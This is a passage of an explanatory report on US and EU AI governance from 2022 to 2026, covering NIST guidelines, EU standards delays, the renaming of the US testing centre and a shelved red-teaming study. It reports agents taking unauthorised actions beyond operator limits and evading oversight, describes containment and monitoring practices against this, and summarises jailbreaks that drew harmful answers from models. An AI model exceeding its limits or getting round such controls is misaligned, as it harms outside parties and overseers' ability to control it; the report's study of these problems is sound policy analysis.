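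Commenters on the first draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could fill in a form with columns for the section, their comment and reasons, and the change they wanted. Grant Deffenbaugh of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute used the form to ask what would happen if an AI system began to act in its own self-interest. There was little room to address that question in a general risk framework in 2022. In 2026, NIST helped write guidance on agents that ignore their operators' limits.

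An organisation using NIST's framework decides who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"), works out where a system will be used and whom it could hurt ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure"), and then deals with the worst of them first ("manage"). NIST set no pass mark, so a hospital and a bank can both use the framework, but a company can also say that it follows the framework without changing much.

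In the United States, a regulator that makes a binding rule normally has to respond to significant public comments, and companies can challenge the rule in court. NIST has no such duty when it writes voluntary guidance, so it can move faster and can also stop halfway without explaining why.

### The guideline NIST didn't finish

That seems to have happened to NIST AI 800-1, the guideline on misuse of powerful models. The US AI Safety Institute published the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days President Biden's order had allowed for AI guidelines. Three companion documents, which had appeared as drafts only a few months before, came out in final form the same day, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

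It set developers seven objectives. They should anticipate how people might misuse a model before building it, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft and measure how much it could help a wrongdoer. They should not release it until the risk is under control, and afterwards they should watch for misuse and tell the public what they find.

Comments on the draft pulled in different directions:

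- The software trade association SIIA wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where nobody yet knew how to carry them out.
- The think tank IAPS wanted the objectives rearranged to follow a model's life, from checks before training to analysis after an incident, as it explained in IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*.
- Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a way to report misuse after release, and for attention to harm that spreads through networks of AI agents.

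NIST published a second draft in January 2025 and said it had used feedback from more than 70 experts. The new version had an appendix on methods for measuring misuse risk. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. This claim fits what NIST said about the revision, though a lobby group has some reason to overstate its success.

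President Trump revoked the order behind NIST's guideline on managing misuse risk five days after the second draft came out. The comment period still ran until 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later event in its timeline. On 2 March 2026, NIST still had both versions on its list of "current drafts". This is weak evidence that work continues, because NIST also leaves superseded drafts on the list, some of them from 2019. No final version or withdrawal notice has surfaced, so NIST most likely stopped working on the guideline.

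The guideline on misuse by hackers and weapon-makers could still have been finished after the change of administration. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, charged the renamed centre with developing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The misuse guideline would have suited that charge quite well. The text is still online and developers can use it, but a lawyer drafting a contract would hesitate to cite an unfinished document from an institute that has since been renamed.

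The centre did keep the numbering. It released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, at the end of January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft advises testers to write down what ability they want to measure and who will use the result, then choose and run the benchmarks, analyse the scores and report them (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). NIST cautioned that benchmarks work best for structured tasks with answers a program can check, and less well where people have to judge the result or take part in the test. The advice is sound but much narrower than that in AI 800-1, since a developer could follow all of it and still release a dangerous model.

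### Zero drafts and the task groups

NIST can publish a guideline on its own, but private organisations run the standards process in the United States, and NIST has one seat among many on their committees.

In 2025, NIST began a pilot programme of "zero drafts" to influence standards committees earlier. A zero draft is a text NIST prepares before any committee has a first draft. NIST publishes an outline, collects ideas from anyone, and writes a fairly complete proposal. It then gives the proposal to a standards organisation, whose members can amend, adopt or drop it under their own rules. The first subjects were how to document datasets and models, and how to test AI systems.

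When NIST writes a complete draft first, the standards committee should save time because it can start by debating the details. People who can't attend years of committee meetings can also contribute, but only until NIST hands the draft over. After that, a company with several experts on the committee can remove whatever it dislikes, and NIST can't insist on keeping it. Standards organisations also commonly charge for the finished standard, while NIST's own publications are free.

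In May 2026, when NIST renamed its consortium of outside organisations after a long public silence, it gave the work on zero drafts to one of six new task groups. ExecutiveGov listed them:

| Task group | What it will do |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Write zero drafts of standards, and tools for checking whether a system suits its intended use |
| Annotation for risks and validity | Help build a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and effects through ARIA, a NIST evaluation programme |
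| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify the gaps and open questions in evaluation science |
| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning |
| Documentation cards | Produce standard templates for describing datasets, models and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share new approaches to measuring these risks |

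NIST invited organisations with relevant skills to apply to join the consortium and said it would choose them on a first-come, first-served basis. That is a strange way to choose advisers on biological weapons, although applicants also had to describe their expertise and planned contribution. By October the consortium had a Task Group 8 on the abilities, monitoring and containment of agents.

### Ten practices for agents that break the rules

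On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test powerful agents. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan had called for work on AI incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The three agencies issued the practices as version 1.0, not as a draft, after members of Task Group 8 gave feedback.

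NIST planned for that task group to include organisations that build and test highly capable agents, the same organisations the practices address. They know best how such agents fail, but they also have an interest in advice that costs them little to follow.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set, or escapes human oversight. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. An unauthorised payment, or an unauthorised message to an outsider, could count even if the agent hasn't hacked anything. If an attacker hijacks the agent with planted instructions, the incident doesn't count, because the agencies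 treat the agent's actions as instructed. They define near-misses separately because a near-miss can expose a weak control before anyone gets hurt.

Most of the detailed advice concerns preparation. Developers should:

- give an agent only the access its task requires, on machines they use once and then discard
- let it reach only approved addresses on the network, through a gateway they monitor
- tell it clearly what the task covers and which rules apply
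- block routes by which it could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved
- assume that it will often find and exploit any mistake in the setup
- build a quick way to shut it down, and rehearse using it

Developers should also bring in outside auditors, and start or resume a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The Vanguard USA described the later stages. Developers should test their monitors by attacking them, and can plant "canaries", decoys that raise the alarm if an agent reaches a place it shouldn't. They should have a policy for shutting down when a monitor fails or an agent misbehaves. After an incident, they should preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and check that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting.

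Finally, the agencies ask developers to report control incidents and near-misses to the US centre and the NSA and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible. Some companies are already legally required to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA.

The practices would have been useful to UK AISI before its accident in July because they cover open internet access, live monitoring and clear instructions. But they leave developers a lot of discretion. Several apply only "where possible", and the agencies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and left a common scale of incident severity for future work.

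An executive at the security company Mitiga also objected, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance wasn't written for the outside parties affected by agents' unauthorised actions. By his count, four leading developers disclosed about 30 such actions between July and October, and roughly half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He added that the monitoring advice leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems.

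Mitiga sells incident response, and its article's headline goes too far. One of the ten practices covers coordination with affected parties, and another part of the guidance tells developers to set up a channel for outsiders' reports. But "as early as feasible" sets no specific deadline, and the article's examples of delay are hard to dismiss. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened.

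NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the May workshop warned that an AI agent could do damage faster than people could respond. Because the guide is built around human responders, it may need broader changes than an added chapter.

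### Measuring uplift

NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), covers how to measure "uplift", the extent to which an AI model makes a person better at a task, in this case a harmful one. NIST published it on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. The 90-day comment period is twice as long as the one for the first draft of AI 800-1. Developers don't have to comply with the draft, and the final version will also be advisory.

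Agreed methods would help because uplift is easy to define and hard to measure. If a share *p*₁ of people succeed with the model and a share *p*₀ succeed without it, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. With *n* people in each group, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Suppose 20 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 10 of 50 complete it without. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points, which ranges from hardly worrying to alarming. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 11 to 29 points. Few testers can recruit and supervise 400 people in a laboratory before a developer releases its next model.

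The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. Internet search now often includes AI-written answers, so people "without AI" may still get some help from AI. Testers could let the group use last year's models, which would show how much the new model adds, or forbid AI altogether, which would show how much AI adds in total. Both options are reasonable, but they can give very different numbers for the same model.

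Benchmarks are cheaper than trials with people but give weaker evidence of uplift. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a benchmark the data company Scale AI built to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

### When advice becomes binding

A NIST guideline can gain legal force if someone else writes it into a law or contract. Procurement rules require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the same could happen to draft SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres, once NIST finishes it. The article advises companies to comment while they still can and describes NIST as generally receptive. Some state AI laws also cite NIST texts.

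Leaving a guideline unfinished is therefore a greater loss than it might seem for a voluntary document. If AI 800-1 had been finished, a procurement officer who wanted AI suppliers to manage misuse risk in 2026 could have cited it in one line of a contract. Without a final version, the officer has to write the requirements from scratch or leave them out.

### Europe's harmonised standards

EU product laws are designed to set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Under the AI Act, a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device, must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The Act doesn't specify how accurate the system must be or what an overseer needs to see on the screen.

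The European Commission asks for standards to fill these gaps. In May 2023 it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The work went to the two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21.

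National bodies send experts to JTC 21 to negotiate a draft, then consult on it at home, comment and vote. The Commission checks whether the resulting standard covers what the law requires and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that it doesn't. A company may instead demonstrate compliance in another way, but that is usually more expensive and less certain.

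None of the requested standards was ready by the deadline. The Commission had requested them a year before the EU finished the AI Act, so the experts began work while the law was still changing. They also couldn't simply adopt existing international standards. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Committees have much less experience writing tests for whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly than for whether a machine guard will hold. Most of the experts also have other jobs, and they need broad agreement at each stage.

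In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC assigned small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and decided that a draft that did well in the national consultation could skip the final vote. The first draft, on quality management, went out for consultation at the end of that month.

The law's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both sets of duties, largely because the standards weren't ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. That was six days before the first set of duties was due to begin. The first set now starts on 2 December 2027 and the second on 2 August 2028, delays of sixteen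 and twelve months.

Companies reasonably complained that they would face fines for falling short of requirements that nobody had yet turned into a workable test, and that small firms couldn't afford to develop their own tests. The Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if standards were late, but it chose to postpone the duties instead. The late standards were only one reason for the delay. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and many politicians wanted lighter regulation anyway.

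Companies employ many of the experts who write these standards, and some of those companies gain when the duties start later, which gives them an incentive to delay the standards. The push to speed up in October 2025 suggests that the committee wasn't deliberately delaying its work. Even so, the EU was right to choose fixed starting dates over the Commission's original proposal, which would have made the dates depend partly on when standards and other guidance became available, with a final cut-off. Another late standard won't automatically postpone the duties, though legislators could vote for another delay.

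### The Code of Practice

The postponement didn't change the duties of frontier model developers, which began in August 2025. These developers have no harmonised standard to follow, so the Act provides a Code of Practice to use in the meantime.

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI Office organised the work. They began in autumn 2024, took comments from nearly 1,000 participants on three drafts, and published the final text on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers whose models may pose systemic risk.

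Under the third chapter, a developer writes a framework explaining how it will identify and limit severe risks, including help with weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests each model against those limits and sends the AI Office a report. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

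Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A signatory can use the code to show the Commission that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to make its own case. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has the same legal duties.

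The American practices of October 2026 and the European code overlap a good deal, including on monitoring, outside evaluators and incident reports. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic may find the American text more useful because it explains in more detail how to contain an agent. But either company can ignore the request to tell the US centre about an incident without penalty, while a company that fails to report a serious incident in Europe may be breaking the law.

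### What happens when a text is late

| Text | Work began | State | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 | Final, January 2023 | None by itself |
| NIST AI 800-1 | First draft July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025; apparently abandoned | None |
| Ten incident practices | Workshop May 2026 | Published October 2026 | None by themselves |
| Draft SP 2400-801 | First draft November 2026 | Comments until February 2027 | None |
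| EU standards for high-risk systems | Request May 2023 | Missed the April 2025 deadline | Presumption of conformity, once in the Official Journal |
| EU Code of Practice | Autumn 2024 | Published July 2025 | Signatories can use it to show compliance |

No developer's obligations changed when NIST stopped work on AI 800-1, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. JTC 21's missed deadline did more damage because the timing of new EU duties depended on its text. Employers, banks and police forces across the EU gained more than a year before those duties applied to their AI systems. The European delay was also public, and it forced the Commission to propose a remedy and legislators to vote on it. NIST never had to account for its missing guideline in that way.

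The Code of Practice was also late. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, and it came out ten weeks later. The duties it supports still began on 2 August, as planned, but the Commission couldn't impose fines for breaching them for another year, which gave companies time to adjust. The Commission could have handled high-risk systems similarly, by starting the duties on time and delaying the penalties until companies had standards to follow.

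## Revoked orders, renamed institutes and shelved reports

Other American work stalled in 2025 along with NIST's guideline on misuse. Within five months of taking office, the Trump administration had revoked the order behind the AI Safety Institute and changed the institute's name and mission. By then, the director had left and a finished report on flaws in AI systems remained unpublished. But the institute remained open. Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year, with much less disruption.

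### The revocation of Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order was 59th on the list. His stated reasons were about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and he didn't mention AI.

Three days later, he gave reasons specific to AI in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that American AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and that existing policies were barriers to innovation. His supporters talked mostly about speed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster".

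The requirement for developers to send the government their safety test results ended immediately, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and work on a permanent reporting rule also stopped. Commerce had proposed that rule only in September 2024, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. If Commerce had finished it, the new administration would probably have had to repeal it through a formal procedure that allowed time for objections.

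The argument about speed is rather weak against this duty, which applied only to a handful of companies training very large models. They had to share plans and results but didn't have to wait for approval. A better objection is that Biden used a national defence law, the Defense Production Act, to collect information about software. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported continuing the government's AI work, acknowledged that this choice was controversial. Congress had never voted on whether AI developers should report to the government.

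The revocation also removed the legal force that the reporting duty would have given NIST's red-teaming guidance.

Most other work could continue because it didn't depend on Biden's order. Both of Trump's January orders left the powers Congress had given agencies intact, and NIST doesn't need a presidential order to write voluntary guidelines, run tests or sign research agreements. Congress had asked for the AI Risk Management Framework. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived, and American government testers were testing Anthropic's safeguards by attacking them before the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after the revocation.

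This didn't make the surviving work secure. In his second order, Trump told three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American "dominance" in AI. If that would take time, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. In his first order, he had given the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. The October 2024 memorandum that put the institute at the centre of government testing was among those under review. NIST's staff therefore knew they could keep working, but they didn't know which of their texts the White House would accept.

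Congress played no part in the revocation. Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House about it eight weeks later, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He cited laws on national emergencies because Biden's order had also amended a 2015 emergency order on hacking. He assured Congress that the hacking emergency remained in effect but did not discuss AI testing.

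### The director and her staff

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure on LinkedIn and left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after the revocation. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her exit left the institute's direction under Trump unclear.

Kelly's departure is weak evidence of what the next president planned for the institute, because someone so closely tied to one president's policy would often leave under the next. She had worked in Biden's White House, and its deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, had called her a "driving force" behind the AI order, The Washington Times (2024) reported when she took the job. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, says she helped write the order.

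At least some of the technical staff stayed. Paul Christiano had become the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, and Transformer still counted him among the centre's researchers in 2026. For a body of a few dozen people, keeping such staff probably mattered more than who ran it, because much of what testers know isn't written down and a new director can't quickly replace them.

### A new name and a new task list

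On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) lists six tasks for CAISI. The institute's earlier mandate was looser. In 2024 Kelly summarised it as developing guidelines, evaluating models and pursuing fundamental research, and the department's founding announcement also included standards for authenticating AI-generated content.

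| CAISI's tasks, June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Wrote guidelines on safety as well as security | Kept, but narrower |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and tested models before release | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
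| Compare American and adversaries' AI, and follow the adoption of foreign systems and international competition | Not among its stated tasks | New |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not among its stated tasks | New |
| Work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, which already included the three departments | Kept and widened |
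| Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and help ensure US dominance of international standards | Brought other countries' institutes together in the International Network | From cooperation towards competition |
| None | Fundamental research, and standards for authenticating AI-generated content | No longer listed |

None of the six new tasks mentions safety. But the institute had begun to focus on national security before Trump took office, when NIST announced the TRAINS Taskforce. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers fitted the new administration's priorities, which probably helped the institute survive.

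The new tasks were a bigger change. A testing body has a reason to prefer some results if it must also report on international competition and defend American companies against foreign regulation. After Lutnick used CAISI's DeepSeek study to claim American dominance, readers abroad could reasonably wonder whether the centre would have promoted the opposite result as much.

Lutnick's reasons for the change are hard to follow. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute relied on voluntary cooperation and had no power to censor or limit anyone. In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory.

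Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In a second article a month later, Carvao saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie gave the opposite view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation: the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name with support from both parties. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported more attention to the potential of commercial AI alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities. In early 2026 Obernolte, the Republican who wanted to codify the centre, told a House hearing that the old and new versions had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk.

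Obernolte was right about the functions. The centre kept its agreements, its place in NIST and its annual appropriation, and it went on working with its British counterpart, UK AISI. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest to find new attacks on AI agents, which the two held with the security company Gray Swan. Carvao had a point about the priorities, because the centre lost its explicit remit to study problems that nobody had yet demonstrated.

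That restriction turned out to be looser than it looked. The phrase "demonstrable risks" seemed to exclude the risk that AI systems might escape human control, which many officials still regarded as speculative in mid-2025. After the incidents of summer 2026, that risk was easy to demonstrate, and by October NIST was publishing practices for dealing with it. But a centre allowed to study loss of control in 2025, without waiting for a demonstration, might have had the advice ready before the incidents.

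### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Trump had asked for it within 180 days of his second January order. The plan gave the centre many tasks, including leading evaluations of frontier models for national security risks and studying Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. This confirmed that the administration wanted government testing to continue.

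However, according to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), the plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The administration's reason, which Trump had given in January, was that AI policy should not promote a social agenda. Critics can fairly reply that false information is also a practical defect that organisations need to manage regardless of politics, as when a bank's chatbot invents the terms of a loan.

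### Britain's change of name

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, less than four months before Lutnick's announcement. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

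This was a real reduction in one respect. The government's 2023 plan for the institute had included societal harms such as bias, and the British regulators that deal with discrimination don't have the same access to unreleased models. Kyle needed only to announce his decision, because no statute specified what the institute had to study.

The institute's work otherwise continued. It kept its staff, and four months later the Treasury funded it for several more years. It still studied whether models deceive their testers or act against instructions, although a strict reading of "security" might have excluded both. Its 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 would have been equally suitable for an institute with "safety" in its name. The British change mostly affected emphasis and presentation, while the American one added new purposes to the testing.

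Both governments had political reasons to drop the word "safety", which had come to suggest caution and regulation at a time when they wanted investment from the companies they were testing. "Security" sounds more urgent and is harder to oppose in a budget negotiation. The change may have helped both bodies keep their funding, though neither government has said so.

### The red-teaming report that NIST didn't publish

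A finished report on how AI systems fail went unpublished. It came from Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme NIST set up to study how AI applications behave when people use them.

The first of the exercise's two stages was an online contest that NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran in September and October 2024. It was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how contestants tried to make three language models break their rules. They got a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to invent facts and a television guide to reveal plot twists.

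The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, in person, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October. Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the targets were:

- Llama, Meta's openly downloadable language model
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
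- Synthesia's generator of video avatars
- a security product from Robust Intelligence, a company that Cisco later bought

The participants worked in two teams through a testing interface made for the event. They tried to make each system produce harmful output in six categories of risk, then judged whether the categories were useful. The categories came from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guidance on generative AI, which it had published three months earlier.

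In two days the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, would explain how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Other systems revealed personal data or helped plan cyberattacks. The teams also found that NIST had defined some of its risk categories too vaguely for testers to apply.

The figure of 139 counts successes without giving the number of attempts. The Decoder estimates that about 40 researchers took part, which works out to three or four successes each. More people or another day would almost certainly have produced a higher number. The count also doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones, and the companies have had two years to change their products. It shows that the safeguards of 2024 were easy to get round, which few specialists would have disputed.

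The criticism of NIST AI 600-1 was probably the more valuable result, because companies were already using that guidance. Two teams of skilled testers couldn't tell what belonged in a category, so a compliance officer reading it alone was unlikely to. Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral student who took part, told reporters that publishing the report would have helped show how the framework works in a real test.

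### Why it stayed unpublished

WIRED first reported the story in August 2025. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter said that NIST had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that NIST never published the report and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025.

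If this account is right, officials shelved the report without being told to, because they expected the incoming administration to dislike it. They had some reason to expect this, since Trump had promised to revoke Biden's AI order and the exercise covered misinformation, a subject his allies associated with censorship.

Participants offered other theories. One anonymous participant blamed hostility to anything resembling DEI. Others thought the government had lost interest in everyday harms and now cared mainly about weapons of mass destruction, or that it wanted better relations with large technology companies. None appears to have seen a written decision, and the Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

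The change of president also can't be the whole explanation. A former NIST employee told WIRED that releasing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too, and compared the situation with earlier political interference in research on climate change and tobacco. NIST depends on companies to volunteer their products for tests, and publishing a list of 139 failures could discourage them. That would have been a reason for caution under either party.

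A year later the organisers, Kennedy and colleagues, still attributed the Arlington exercise to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". But they also thanked their colleagues at NIST and explained that the exercise tested a NIST document, which strongly suggests that the partner was NIST.

Leaving the report unpublished became more awkward when the Action Plan came out. The plan proposed that federal agencies hold hackathons in which outsiders test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses, much as had happened in Arlington. It also called for changes to NIST's risk guidance. NIST's report examined how that guidance failed in practice, so anyone revising it would have wanted to read the report first.

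### What NIST published instead

The Arlington report was one of several AI documents that NIST held back, according to MPost. Neither MPost nor The Decoder names the others, so outsiders can't check whether any were published later, perhaps under different titles.

In November 2025, NIST published a separate report on the wider ARIA pilot, which could easily be mistaken for the missing one. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications from five organisations and the three mild scenarios of the online round. In one scenario, testers tried to extract a television spoiler, which stood in for private or dangerous information. The report labels the applications in its examples with letters instead of names.

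The work has technical value. It showed that conversations are difficult to judge even when the subject is harmless. According to the appendices in NIST (2025), before the annotators aligned their standards, they couldn't decide in 111 of 741 judgements (15%) whether an application had broken its rules. Results also depended heavily on the testing method. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, one meal planner scored 6.3 when NIST ran a fixed set of prompts, 3.4 when red-teamers attacked it and 2.8 when ordinary people used it. A company that relied on only one of these methods could reach a quite different view of its product's risk depending on which it chose.

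ARIA continued after the report was shelved, and NIST lists a manual for planning evaluations of this kind, dated September 2026. The public can read how NIST tested for spoilers and unsuitable recipes, but it learned of the results from Arlington, on terrorism, privacy and hacking, only through the press.

Shelving is also harder to notice than revocation or renaming. Trump had to publish his orders, and Lutnick announced the new name. An unpublished report has no public draft or comment period, and nobody has to withdraw it. This one became known because dozens of outsiders had taken part and some were willing to talk. A study written entirely by government employees could have disappeared without outsiders knowing it existed.

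### The silence of the consortium

NIST's AI Safety Consortium had about 280 members, who left no public record of their work. It went quiet, apparently without anyone deciding that it should. This began under Biden, so a change of policy in 2025 can't fully explain it.

In July 2025 the Action Plan gave the consortium a new purpose, recommending that its members work with the government on a science of measurement that would "promote the development of AI". NIST acted on this about ten months later, when it renamed and reorganised the consortium in May 2026. FedScoop noted that this was the first news of the group in some time. Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, said the agency wanted to expand its measurement work by drawing on the wider community. He presented this as a way to encourage innovation and did not explain why the group had been quiet.

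Hundreds of organisations had offered people, data and computing time, yet NIST did not publish even a list of meetings, which would not have exposed anybody's secrets. This suggests that little was happening. The members may still have been busy in private, where companies talk more freely about the weaknesses of their products. NIST was also short of staff to run a group this large.

The consortium was easy to revive because it had never formally ended and its members' agreements were still in place. Within six months of the renaming, one of its task groups was commenting on the practices for incidents with AI agents. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but NIST asked them to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. Organisations that had joined in 2024 to work on AI safety could sign it or leave.

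## How control of US model testing moved to the White House and security agencies in 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US centre and changed its tasks but kept it as the government's main tester of unreleased models. In 2026 the centre lost much of that role, although it stayed open within NIST and kept its $10 million appropriation. White House officials removed a director, stopped the centre from publishing its assessments and later arranged for senior staff to report to them. Meanwhile, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models need special review.

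Much of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so some of these events are better established than others.

| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the centre's new director | Several press accounts; the motive rests on unnamed officials |
| May | An announcement of three testing agreements disappears from the web | Anyone could see that it had gone; unnamed people say the White House ordered it |
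| 2 June | Trump signs Order 14409 | Published text |
| June | White House officials tell the centre to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed people, though the later silence fits |
| 1 August | Deadline for the order's testing framework | A White House official says agencies met it; the framework is unpublished |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the reports have stopped | Press account |
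| By early November | The next director resigns | Press account, without a date or reason |
| By 12 October | The centre becomes CAISSI | Public |
| October | Senior staff begin to move under White House officials | Unnamed current and former officials |

### A director and an announcement

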